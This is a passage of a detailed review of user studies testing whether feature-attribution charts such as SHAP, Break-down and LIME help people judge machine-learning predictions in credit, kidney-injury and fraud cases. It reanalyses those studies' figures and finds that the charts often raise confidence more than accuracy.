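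One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole. When participants could judge a statement from the explanation, they answered correctly 68% of the time with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual (a sentence about what change would alter the prediction), and 50% with the model's own formula or tree. When the explanation did not give enough information to judge a statement, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the counterfactual and significantly less often with the bar chart. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they could not answer.

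For example, one open statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. Readers could not tell from the bars whether this was true, because the bars showed importance without direction. SHAP and Break-down bars do show direction, so readers of those charts would not face exactly this problem. They could still make a similar mistake, such as inferring the effect of repaying a debt from the length of the debt bar.

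The question format may have exaggerated the problem, because people generally expect a question to have an answer, and "cannot infer" was the right response to half of the statements. But auditors also expect to find answers in a chart shown next to a prediction, and nobody tells them which conclusions the chart leaves open.

### Legal experts and credit decisions

Domain professionals may find the charts inadequate for other reasons. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on law and AI to imagine being the legal consultant of a bank that explains its automated credit decisions to customers. The explanations included SHAP values, examples of applicants who would have received a different decision, and if-then rules. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews.

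Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the European Union's data protection law. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights, which include contesting a decision. This requires more than reading a chart correctly, since a customer can understand that debt added 22 points and still not know on what grounds to object. The study had so few participants that it is better suited to finding such requirements than to estimating how many lawyers share them.

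### Readers with machine-learning training

Training does not remove all of these difficulties. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 22 with SHAP charts and 24 with LIME charts. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This let them test chart reading on its own, but it also kept participants from using the knowledge an auditor would need to notice an implausible reason.

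Participants studied three homes with explained predictions, then answered questions about how the features influenced the model's prediction for a new home. Overall, scores with SHAP and LIME did not differ significantly. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for a home far from the model's decision boundary to 5.55 for one close to it, but with LIME it did not fall. This would be a problem for auditors, who have most reason to doubt borderline predictions. But the study tested only one home of each kind, so something else about the home near the boundary may have made it harder.

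Several SHAP readers complained about the scale, because the software stretched the bars to fill each plot and small contributions could look as large as big ones. A borrower with contributions of +2.2, +1.8 and −0.2 would get the same chart as the loan applicant with +22, +18 and −2, except for the numbers on the axis. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for all cases. This would probably help an auditor who compares many charts more than someone who sees only one.

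In another task, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that the model had misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 answers with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, which is not a significant difference. After seeing explanations of further cases, including some misclassified ones, they got 23 right with SHAP and 31 with LIME. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the second round used the same two homes and questions.

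According to Jalali and colleagues, 15 of the 22 people with SHAP charts often identified the correct price class but failed to predict the model's answer. They did badly by the usual measure of comprehension, which is whether people can predict the model's output. But an auditor needs to know the correct class, because someone who can predict every output might still never notice that the model is wrong.

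### The untested Break-down sequence

None of these comprehension studies included a Break-down chart, so they cannot confirm or refute Staniak and Biecek's claim that Break-down explanations are easier to interpret. Rago and colleagues' comparison comes closest, since Occlusion-1 also reports differences between describable predictions. They found no clear advantage for this kind of explanation once both methods appeared as charts. But Occlusion-1 has no sequence, so the comparison cannot show whether Break-down's sequence helps or misleads readers.

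Researchers could directly test how laypeople read these charts by showing one group the loan applicant's Break-down waterfall and another group the SHAP waterfall, then asking both what the point between the upper two bars means. The right answer for Break-down is that 30 is the average risk if everyone had the applicant's debt, while for SHAP, 36 is only a running total. The researchers could then ask whether the bars would keep their lengths if the late payment came first. People who treat every waterfall as a ranking would wrongly say yes for Break-down, and people who treat every waterfall as a scenario would wrongly say no for SHAP.

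## The kidney-injury study that showed people both explanations

*The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2023) reports a study in which the same people saw both Break-down charts and Shapley values and judged, as an auditor would, whether a model's predictions were right. The model predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Participants were right in 52.2% of cases with a Break-down chart alone and in 65.8% after they had also seen Shapley values and two ceteris paribus plots. This increase does not show that Shapley values work better than Break-down, because most of it came before the Shapley values appeared and the study was not designed to compare the two.

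### The case for showing several explanations

Baniecki and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which explanation method is best, because each method shows only one aspect of a model. They sort methods by what each one explains (the data, the whole model or one prediction) and how it does so. Break-down and SHAP split a prediction into contributions from each feature, a ceteris paribus plot shows how the prediction changes with one feature, and a histogram shows how common different values are. The "grammar" in the title is a set of rules for which explanation can follow which, based on the idea that every answer raises a new question.

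Their example model estimates the market value of footballers in the video game *FIFA 20* and values Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. An attribution chart shows that his reactions and ball control raise the estimate and his age lowers it. A reader who wants to know how much age matters can then look at a ceteris paribus plot, which shows that the estimate changes more than threefold between the extremes of age. A histogram shows that the vast majority of players are younger than Ronaldo, so the model may be less reliable for players like him. A partial dependence plot, which averages the ceteris paribus curves of all players, shows that age lowers the estimate for other players too.

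Of these four charts, only the histogram gives a direct reason to doubt the estimate.

Break-down and SHAP belong to the same category in this scheme, and Baniecki and colleagues offer either as an answer to the opening question about Ronaldo. Their argument therefore suggests that adding a ceteris paribus plot to a Break-down chart should help more than adding a second attribution chart. A second attribution chart could still help a reader who knows that differences between the two charts indicate interactions.

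### The model and its errors

The kidney data came from 390 patients in one Polish hospital, and the model used 12 features recorded at admission:

- two blood values, creatinine and myoglobin
- five chronic conditions, such as diabetes and hypertension
- five signs of severe or typical COVID-19, such as fever or the need for a ventilator

About 18% of the patients developed a kidney injury. The model was a random forest of 100 trees, each at most three questions deep. To make up for the small number of injuries, the researchers weighted patients by outcome during training, which spread the model's scores fairly evenly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 therefore means only that the model predicts an injury, because it is above the threshold of 0.5, and not that the patient has a 60% risk.

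The model was right for 89.6% of patients and found 86.6% of the injuries, but only 64.4% of its injury predictions were correct. Given the 18% injury rate, nearly four in five of its errors were therefore false alarms. An auditor who knew this would have good reason to doubt predictions of injury more than predictions of no injury, even without a chart.

### Three screens for each patient

Participants judged 12 patients in a questionnaire that took about 45 minutes. For each patient they went through three screens, and each screen kept the charts from the one before:

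| Screen | New charts |
|---|---|
| Break-down screen | a Break-down chart |
| Curve screen | a ceteris paribus plot of the feature with the highest Break-down value |
| Shapley screen | a chart of Shapley values and a ceteris paribus plot of an arbitrarily chosen feature |

On every screen, participants said whether the predicted class was accurate. They could choose "definitely" or "rather" for both yes and no, or "I don't know", and they could change their answer from one screen to the next.

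Participants could also consult explanations of the whole model at any time, including on the Break-down screen. One chart ranked the features by how much shuffling their values reduced the model's performance. Partial dependence plots showed the average effect of the two most important features, along with the distribution of their values.

Baniecki and colleagues deliberately chose six patients for whom the model was wrong, so someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 50%. They do not report telling participants about this high share of errors. If participants were not told, some may have accepted too many predictions.

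### Who took part

Of the 46 people who responded, 31 finished the questionnaire. The researchers excluded one who answered "I don't know" throughout, which left 30 people and 360 answers per screen.

Baniecki and colleagues wanted machine-learning experts rather than laypeople recruited online. They describe their target group as data science practitioners, from students to researchers. Of the 31 who finished, 17 were in the third year of a bachelor's degree, 10 were in their fourth or fifth year, and the remaining four included doctoral students. Everyone had some experience with machine learning, though 12 rated theirs at only 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Four had no experience with explainable machine learning.

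So none of them was a non-expert auditor. Twenty-two had worked on at least one medical machine-learning project, but that experience falls far short of clinical training.

### From 52% to 66%

| Share of answers | Break-down screen | Curve screen | Shapley screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | not reported | 5.2% |

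Baniecki and colleagues tested the changes from the Break-down screen to the Shapley screen with a t test, which compares the average change with its variation, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the ranking of the changes. The p-values were 0.002 and 0.004 for accuracy, 0.004 and 0.018 for definite answers, and 0.007 in both tests for "I don't know".

These tests treat the 12 patients, rather than the 30 participants, as the sample. For each patient, the researchers counted how many participants were right on each screen and then tested the 12 differences. The low p-values suggest that the improvement would also appear for other patients chosen in the same way. They are weaker evidence that it would appear with other participants, and they are no evidence of what caused it.

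Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts "I don't know" as incorrect. The percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

| Answers out of 360 | Break-down screen | Shapley screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 188 | 237 |
| Wrong | 126 | 104 |
| "I don't know" | 46 | 19 |

There were 49 more right answers on the Shapley screen but only 22 fewer wrong ones. The difference of 27 equals the drop in "I don't know" answers. Someone who switches from "I don't know" to a guess has an even chance of being right, which would raise the accuracy figure even if they had learned nothing. Among participants who gave an answer, accuracy rose from about 60% (188 of 314) to just over 69% (237 of 341). That gain of between 9 and 10 percentage points is smaller than the original 13.6 but still considerable.

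### Most of the gain came with the first curve

According to the appendix, 41 of the 49 additional right answers came with the first ceteris paribus plot and only eight with the Shapley values and the second plot. Baniecki and colleagues published no separate tests for these two gains. Applying their t test to the changes in the appendix gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the first gain and about 0.5 for the second, so the second could easily be due to chance.

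Participants nevertheless gave 21 more definite answers on the Shapley screen than on the curve screen. Their certainty grew faster than their accuracy, and certainty helps an auditor only if the answers are correct.

This pattern fits the argument that two explanations of different kinds add more to each other than two of the same kind. But it doesn't prove that Shapley values have little to offer, because people may have settled the easiest cases with the first curve, so any chart added afterwards would have had less effect.

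### The cases that got worse

The averages hide large differences between patients. The table shows the share of participants who were right about six of them:

| Patient | Break-down screen | Curve screen | Shapley screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 11 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

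Accuracy fell for patient 10 on the curve screen and for patients 5, 11 and 12 on the Shapley screen. Most of these declines amount to one or two people, but the decline for patient 12 was larger. Only three participants were right about this patient with the Break-down chart, 16 were right with the first curve, and 10 were right on the Shapley screen. Definite answers about patient 12 also became rarer with each screen, so the additional charts seem to have confused people as well as misled some of them.

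For patient 8, more information at first made participants more certain but no more accurate. Only two of the 30 were right on the Break-down screen and only two on the curve screen, but the number of definite answers rose from six to 13. At least 11 people therefore gave a definite but wrong answer after seeing the curve. Baniecki and colleagues treat rising confidence as a benefit and even as a sign of growing trust, which is hard to accept in a case like this.

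Baniecki and colleagues chart the answers separately for right and wrong predictions, but they do not calculate how often participants rejected the wrong ones, and the appendix tables do not label the patients. The tables still limit what that rate could be. On the Shapley screen, participants gave 85 right answers out of 180 for the six hardest patients and 152 out of 180 for the six easiest, so they must have rejected between 47% and 84% of the wrong predictions. If the model got the six hardest patients wrong, participants failed to reject just over half of its errors when they could see every chart.

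The gain cannot be explained only by the charts making participants more willing to accept predictions. That would have lowered accuracy for the patients whom the model got wrong, but the tables show no fall for any of the 12 patients between the Break-down screen and the Shapley screen. Fewer "I don't know" answers could still have hidden a small shift towards acceptance.

### What participants said influenced them

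After the Shapley screen for each patient, participants named the information that had influenced their decision most:

| Information | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Break-down chart | 16.7% |
| First ceteris paribus plot | 27.5% |
| Shapley values, the second ceteris paribus plot, or both | 35.3% |
| Comparison with explanations of the whole model | 19.2% |
| Nothing (a random answer) or something else | 1.3% |

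Baniecki and colleagues point out that the later explanations had more impact. But the option for the Shapley screen covers two charts. If the charts had mattered equally, its 35.3% would be less than 18% for each, close to the figure for Break-down. Participants had also just looked at the Shapley screen when they answered.

These ratings also do not match the accuracy figures. Participants named the Shapley screen most often, although it accounted for only eight of the 49 additional right answers. One possible reason is that a chart can feel influential because it confirms an answer someone has already given. It can also change many answers without raising the number of right ones, if as many people switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

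### Why the results do not rank the two methods

Nobody in the study saw Shapley values without Break-down, and the screens always came in the same order. If participants had started with Shapley values and ended with Break-down, their accuracy would probably also have risen, because the last screen would still have contained the most information. Participants also saw the second ceteris paribus plot for the first time together with the Shapley values, so even the small gain on that screen could be due to the plot.

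Participants also had more time to think, and some people would probably correct a hasty answer if they saw the same Break-down chart three times in a row. A separate group that did this would have shown how much of the improvement came from taking another look. Baniecki and colleagues call the answers on the Break-down screen a "control group", but the same people gave all the answers. No screen showed a patient's data and the prediction without a chart, so the effect of Break-down itself is also unknown.

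The choice of patients probably favoured the full set of charts. Before the study, three experts in explainable machine learning judged 24 patients with all the explanations in view, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most. They did this to keep their own views out of the selection, but it removed patients on whom even experts disagreed after seeing all the charts. The researchers did not similarly select patients whose Break-down charts were clear on their own. If they had chosen patients at random, the additional charts might have helped less.

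All participants in the kidney study judged the same fixed set of 12 patients, and the choice of cases can change a study's results. *Selective Explanations* (2023) tested explanations that show only part of the available information. These explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions when the cases were drawn at random, but they had no significant effect on either when the set of cases was fixed, and the trend was slightly negative.

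### What Baniecki and colleagues claim

Most of these objections would be unfair as criticisms of the study's actual hypothesis. Baniecki and colleagues wanted to know whether "juxtaposing complementary explanations" makes them more useful, so it makes sense that the Shapley screen contained everything from the earlier screens. They do not claim that Shapley values are better than Break-down.

They also partly answer the objection about time. They argue that the passage of time is part of sequential analysis, because a person who examines a model step by step learns along the way. This is a reasonable defence of the whole procedure, but it does not show that the added charts caused the improvement. A lender or hospital would need to know that before paying for more charts instead of giving its staff more time.

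Baniecki and colleagues wrote in a preprint that an interactive, sequential analysis "increases" performance and confidence. In the journal version, they softened this to "may increase" accuracy and confidence, and added a warning to interpret the results in light of the study's design, which tested one group before and after.

They also acknowledge that they studied only one prediction task and a few fixed combinations of charts, and that participants filled in a questionnaire. Participants could not choose their own path through modelStudio, the interactive dashboard that Baniecki and colleagues built to put the grammar into practice. The study is therefore better evidence about how people respond to charts shown in a sequence than about how they explore a model interactively.

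They argue less convincingly that the difficulty of the task gives the study high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Power depends on the effect size, the sample size and the variation in the results. A very hard case can reduce power, for example when nearly everyone is wrong about the same patient on two screens.

### Too many charts

At the end, participants could comment on the advantages and problems of seeing more explanations. Of the 19 who described advantages, 18 said they got more information and 13 said they could understand the model better. Eight mentioned greater certainty about the right decision, but only two mentioned a lower risk of making a mistake.

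The 21 people who described problems most often mentioned the effort:

| Problem | Number of participants |
|---|---|
| More analysis and a risk of mental overload | 15 |
| The number of explanations as a limitation | 10 |
| Distraction from the most important factors | 7 |
| Need for clear instructions | 6 |
| Additional uncertainty about the model | 4 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that designers have to adjust the amount of information carefully. These complaints came from people trained in machine learning, who saw at most four charts of a patient at once, so people without that training would probably find the full set even harder. However, the questions prompted participants to think of problems, so the numbers do not show how many would have complained otherwise.

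An additional chart can be useful even if it contributes to overload. Most of the improvement came with the first ceteris paribus plot, which was itself an additional chart. A designer who wanted to limit the load could reasonably start with a Break-down chart and one ceteris paribus plot, then test whether a second attribution chart helps enough to justify the extra reading.

### Similar studies with clinicians

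Baniecki and colleagues wanted to repeat their study with physicians. This would be a useful test because physicians could check the charts against their medical knowledge, which might make the same explanations more informative or make some of them unnecessary.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study that simulated clinical decision support, also supports the idea that combinations of explanations matter, though it tested different kinds. Shown alone, explanations in words led to severe over-reliance, but they could help when clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether its correctness matched that of the advice. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction is therefore especially dangerous, and adding a second explanation could reduce or increase that danger.

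Combined explanations are hard to test fairly because they usually contain more information than single ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which compared feature-based, example-based and combined explanations, also did not control how much information participants received.

The right amount may also differ between workplaces. In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians compared SHAP with other explanation tools. Those in an infectious-disease department preferred SHAP, while those in an emergency department liked both SHAP and Araucana, a tool that demanded more mental effort. The clinicians did not find a third tool, a Bayesian network, comprehensible or helpful. These findings are about which tools the clinicians preferred, not how well they detected wrong predictions.

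## Whether attributions help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

Apparently no published trial has had non-expert auditors judge the same predictions with either Break-down or Shapley values, so the evidence on which method helps them more is indirect. The closest experiments compare SHAP with TreeInterpreter, which, like Break-down, divides a prediction among features along one sequence. Others compare SHAP with a meaningless chart or no chart. In most of these experiments, people who saw attributions did no better at the task but were often more confident.

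### TreeInterpreter against SHAP in fraud detection

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods with three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model, a variant of the random forest, gave every payment a risk score. The analysts accepted or declined payments with intermediate scores. The researchers selected 1,300 such payments from November 2019 so that about half were fraudulent.

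The analysts first saw only the data on each payment, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from TreeInterpreter, SHAP or LIME. All three methods' explanations listed the six largest contributions in the same format, with features that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

| Information | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
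|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |

SHAP's lead of three points over TreeInterpreter could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was higher with each of the three explanations than with the score alone, but these gains were not statistically significant either. The only significant difference in accuracy was the drop when the analysts first saw the score (p = 0.08, with a lenient threshold of 0.1). Jesus and colleagues suspect that the score misled the analysts because all the payments were close to the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. Decisions were faster with TreeInterpreter than with SHAP or LIME.

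The accuracy figures also depend on small differences in the share of fraudulent payments in each sample. The published rates imply that this share was 46% in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. The analysts accepted most payments, so additional fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates would put accuracy with data only (60.1%) almost level with SHAP (59.5%), followed by LIME (58.5%), TreeInterpreter (56.4%) and the score (52.7%).

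SHAP and TreeInterpreter had similar results even though they showed the analysts different charts. On average, the two methods had only 53% of their top six features in common. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which simulated the analysts' decisions, also measured how well the explanations matched the features that analysts considered important. For fraudulent payments, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, SHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, with overlapping margins of error. Explanations that name different features can therefore be about equally credible to a professional.

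This result is difficult to apply to Break-down. Jesus and colleagues sorted TreeInterpreter's contributions by size and showed only six of them, so the analysts could not follow the sequence from baseline to prediction, as readers of a Break-down waterfall can. The experiment therefore compared two ways of dividing credit among features but did not test the value of seeing that sequence. The analysts also had no predicted class to accept or reject, because the retailer's system leaves the decision on these payments to people.

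### The more realistic follow-up

The follow-up appeared in 2024. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, returned to the same retailer and the same three analysts with new payments. They made the experiment more like the analysts' daily work:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | about 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
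| Possible decisions | accept, decline | accept, decline, pass on to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | accuracy and error rates | lost revenue |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Meaningless explanations | none | random features, irrelevant features |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It accounts for the size of each payment and the different costs of the two errors. Under the paper's assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, because of fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a legitimate $100 payment has an expected cost of only $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

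| Information | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Passed on | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| with SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
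| with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

None of the three real explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of payments passed on, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also did not differ significantly from each other. They slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment, respectively.

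Six seconds of this 16-second delay come from an assumption. Amarasinghe and colleagues add 600 seconds for each payment that an analyst passes on, and analysts passed on one percentage point more payments with SHAP than with the score alone. That increase was not significant, so the extra reading time is probably nearer ten seconds.

Analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. With SHAP, they caught 38% of frauds, down from 49%. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this drop amounts to about eight more missed frauds and may be due to chance. The drop was the same with random explanations, so the content of SHAP's charts is unlikely to be the cause.

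Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here, since approving every payment would score 85%, more than the analysts did in any condition.

### Which design changes altered the conclusion

Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase in accuracy with explanations, compared with the score alone, was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant increase to the explanations, and they describe their own conclusion as drastically different. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

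The new measure, regret, changed the conclusion about the score. In 2024, showing the score raised accuracy by almost six points but hardly affected regret, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments without catching more fraud. The change of measure cannot be why the explanations stopped helping, since they did not improve ordinary accuracy in 2024 either.

A different mix of payments does not explain it either, at least not through its effect on how accuracy is calculated. Applying the 2024 error rates to a sample that is half fraudulent gives an accuracy of 68.7% for the score, 64.2% for TreeInterpreter and 63.9% for SHAP, so the explanations would still not have shown a gain.

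The studies differ mainly in how well the analysts performed with the score alone. In 2021, they caught 25% of the frauds and flagged almost 20% of the legitimate payments, barely better than declining payments at random. They agreed with one another on shared cases no more often than expected by chance. In 2024, they caught 49% of the frauds and flagged 12% of the legitimate payments. Some of the apparent gain from explanations in 2021 may therefore have been a recovery from unusually poor performance with the score alone. But the lower fraud rate and the option of passing cases on could also have changed how the analysts worked, and the researchers changed everything at once, so the effects can't be separated.

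Neither study had enough analysts to give each condition its own group. All three analysts saw the explanations after the stages without them, so improvement from practice could have hidden a harmful effect of the explanations or been mistaken for a helpful one. In the 2024 study, the analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the meaningless ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

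In interviews, the analysts asked for information on how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant data, which would save time. Neither Break-down nor SHAP meets the first request, because neither links the chart to the outcomes of earlier cases.

### The same cases before and after SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, used a task closer to the auditor's. They asked 102 undergraduates in an introductory machine-learning course to judge whether each of ten predictions from a random forest was correct. Every prediction was that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so the students had to separate true alerts from false ones.

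The students first saw the baseline, the model's score and five facts about the person. They answered, then saw the SHAP chart for the same person and answered again. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. This difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that the true difference was less than five percentage points in either direction.

This result is therefore more informative than an ordinary failure to find an effect. The fixed order also gave SHAP an advantage, because the students had a second chance to think, as participants in the kidney-injury study did.

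Weerts and colleagues did not report how many of the ten alerts were false, so it is unclear whether a student who accepted all of them would have scored above the average. They also did not report separate rates for true and false alerts, so a change in over-reliance could have gone unnoticed.

A second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate students of computer science or data science who knew the basics of SHAP. They judged predictions, based on 13 features, of whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. Each person saw half of the cases with SHAP and half without, and saw no case twice. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

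Before this experiment, 20 other students estimated how each feature would affect the prediction. Their estimates provided a measure of how well SHAP matched human intuition. The data did not show that SHAP helped more when it matched intuition. If anything, people did worse on those cases, whether or not they saw the chart. This result missed the study's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.026 against 0.005), but it is what one would expect if a model's most misleading errors come with credible reasons.

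SHAP did influence how participants thought. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw that absences had a large SHAP value mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with two of the 20 people without the chart. Participants' reasoning seemed to change in this way for five of the 14 cases the researchers examined.

The undergraduates also discussed their answers in groups and wrote 22 reports. Apart from the facts about the person, they most often cited the model's score as evidence. They used SHAP in three ways:

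- They took a plausible explanation as a sign that the prediction was right.
- They adjusted the score in their minds when an explanation seemed implausible. For example, one group thought a low score should be higher because a capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense to them.
- In rare cases, they changed their own view because of the explanation.

Adjusting the score when the reason given for it is implausible is the kind of check an auditor should make, but the accuracy figures suggest that it did not help the students much on balance. Relying on the score makes sense only if it is accurate as a probability, and Weerts and colleagues point out that it often is not.

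### Confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same

In the 2024 fraud experiment, the analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, this share rose by more than ten further percentage points. The analysts also said more often that they had enough information, but their decisions did not improve.

The analysts were less confident with random and irrelevant explanations than with real ones, even though they saw the meaningless explanations last, so practice alone cannot explain the increase in confidence. They apparently noticed whether an explanation made sense, and this affected their confidence more than the quality of their decisions. That could be harmful in auditing, because a confident auditor has less reason to seek a second opinion. But the analysts did not pass on significantly fewer payments for a second opinion,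 so their higher confidence may have had little practical effect.

A larger experiment from April 2026 also separates confidence from accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose comparison of eight Shapley definitions appeared earlier, asked 37 people to review cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income, home loans and card fraud. Five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew both machine learning and Shapley values. The group made 3,735 judgements, some with an explanation and some without. Each explanation was a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences about them, shown next to the model's score.

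The table shows odds ratios relative to no explanation. A value of 1 means no change, and a value above 1 means correct decisions or higher confidence became more likely.

| Shapley definition | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
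| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 |

No version had a significant effect on accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that the mean baseline, conditional and search counterfactual versions in particular substantially raised confidence. Their summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too broad, because the uniform version had almost no effect on it. The marginal version, which overwrites absent features as in the loan example, also had no clear effect on it.

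The experiment found no significant gain in accuracy, but it does not rule out a modest gain that would still be useful. The most favourable estimate is for the joint-marginal version. If people were right in 70% of cases without an explanation, the estimate implies that they would be right in about 74% with this version, with a margin of error from about 66% to 80%. A dramatic effect on accuracy is unlikely for any of these charts.

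Its evidence on over-reliance is more worrying. For each unit of error in the model's score, measured as its distance from the true outcome, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. People were therefore much more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong, but only a little less confident. The 81% figure does not measure how many people simply followed the score, because an unusual case can mislead a person and a model independently.

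Participants responded differently to the model's uncertainty. A similar step towards a borderline score reduced the odds of higher confidence by 56% but had no clear effect on accuracy. People could recognise a borderline score but couldn't tell when a confident score was wrong. This agrees with Weerts and colleagues' observation that the score was a leading source of evidence.

The professional analysts were not clearly more accurate than the other participants. This is weak evidence about professionals in their own field, because there were only five of them and the tasks ranged from card fraud to maternal health.

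### Comparing SHAP with a meaningless chart

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed some participants charts with random bars. Comparing a chart only with no explanation cannot show whether people responded to the chart's content or merely to its presence. They recruited 796 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk for the experiment, which is the largest with laypeople discussed here.

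Participants had to choose the better of two models that predicted prices for Airbnb listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate. In each of ten rounds, participants saw two bar charts of features, one for each model. The charts showed SHAP values, weights from a linear regression (ridge or lasso), or random numbers.

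| Explanation | Numerical features only | With categories added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People chose the better model in 61.6% of rounds with SHAP, almost seven percentage points more than with the random chart. The difference was nine points when the data included categories such as the type of room, and three points without them.

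The random chart is a better baseline for these numbers than guessing. With categories added, people chose correctly in 60.2% of rounds with the random chart, even though it contained no information. The 69.5% for SHAP is therefore a gain of 9.3 points over the random chart, compared with almost 20 over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing, despite instructions not to rely on this. That strategy would be correct in six of ten rounds with categories and five of ten without them, which closely matches the results for the random chart.

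When the data included categories, people did much worse with ridge regression explanations than with random bars. So a simple, meaningful explanation can lead to worse decisions than a meaningless one. The number of features in the chart had no measurable effect on performance in this task.

These results somewhat favour SHAP, but the participants were comparing two models, and could see how large each model's error was on the example, rather than judging whether individual predictions were right. An auditor who has to accept or reject a prediction before the outcome is known has no second model to compare and cannot see the error. The study also had no group without charts, so it cannot show whether SHAP was better than showing the errors alone.

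### Finding a repeated fault in a model

The strongest result in SHAP's favour also concerns the model as a whole. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs to answer questions from the same information that people would receive. They wanted to discard unhelpful explanations before paying for a user study. In one task, people judged whether a model had learned from data with a systematic error. Those who saw SHAP values recognized such an error more often than those who saw only the model's predictions.

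The error was that someone had replaced missing values with the feature's average. If a lender did this with unknown debts, many past borrowers would appear to owe exactly the average amount, and the model could learn a false rule about them. The same oddity might then appear in many applicants' charts.

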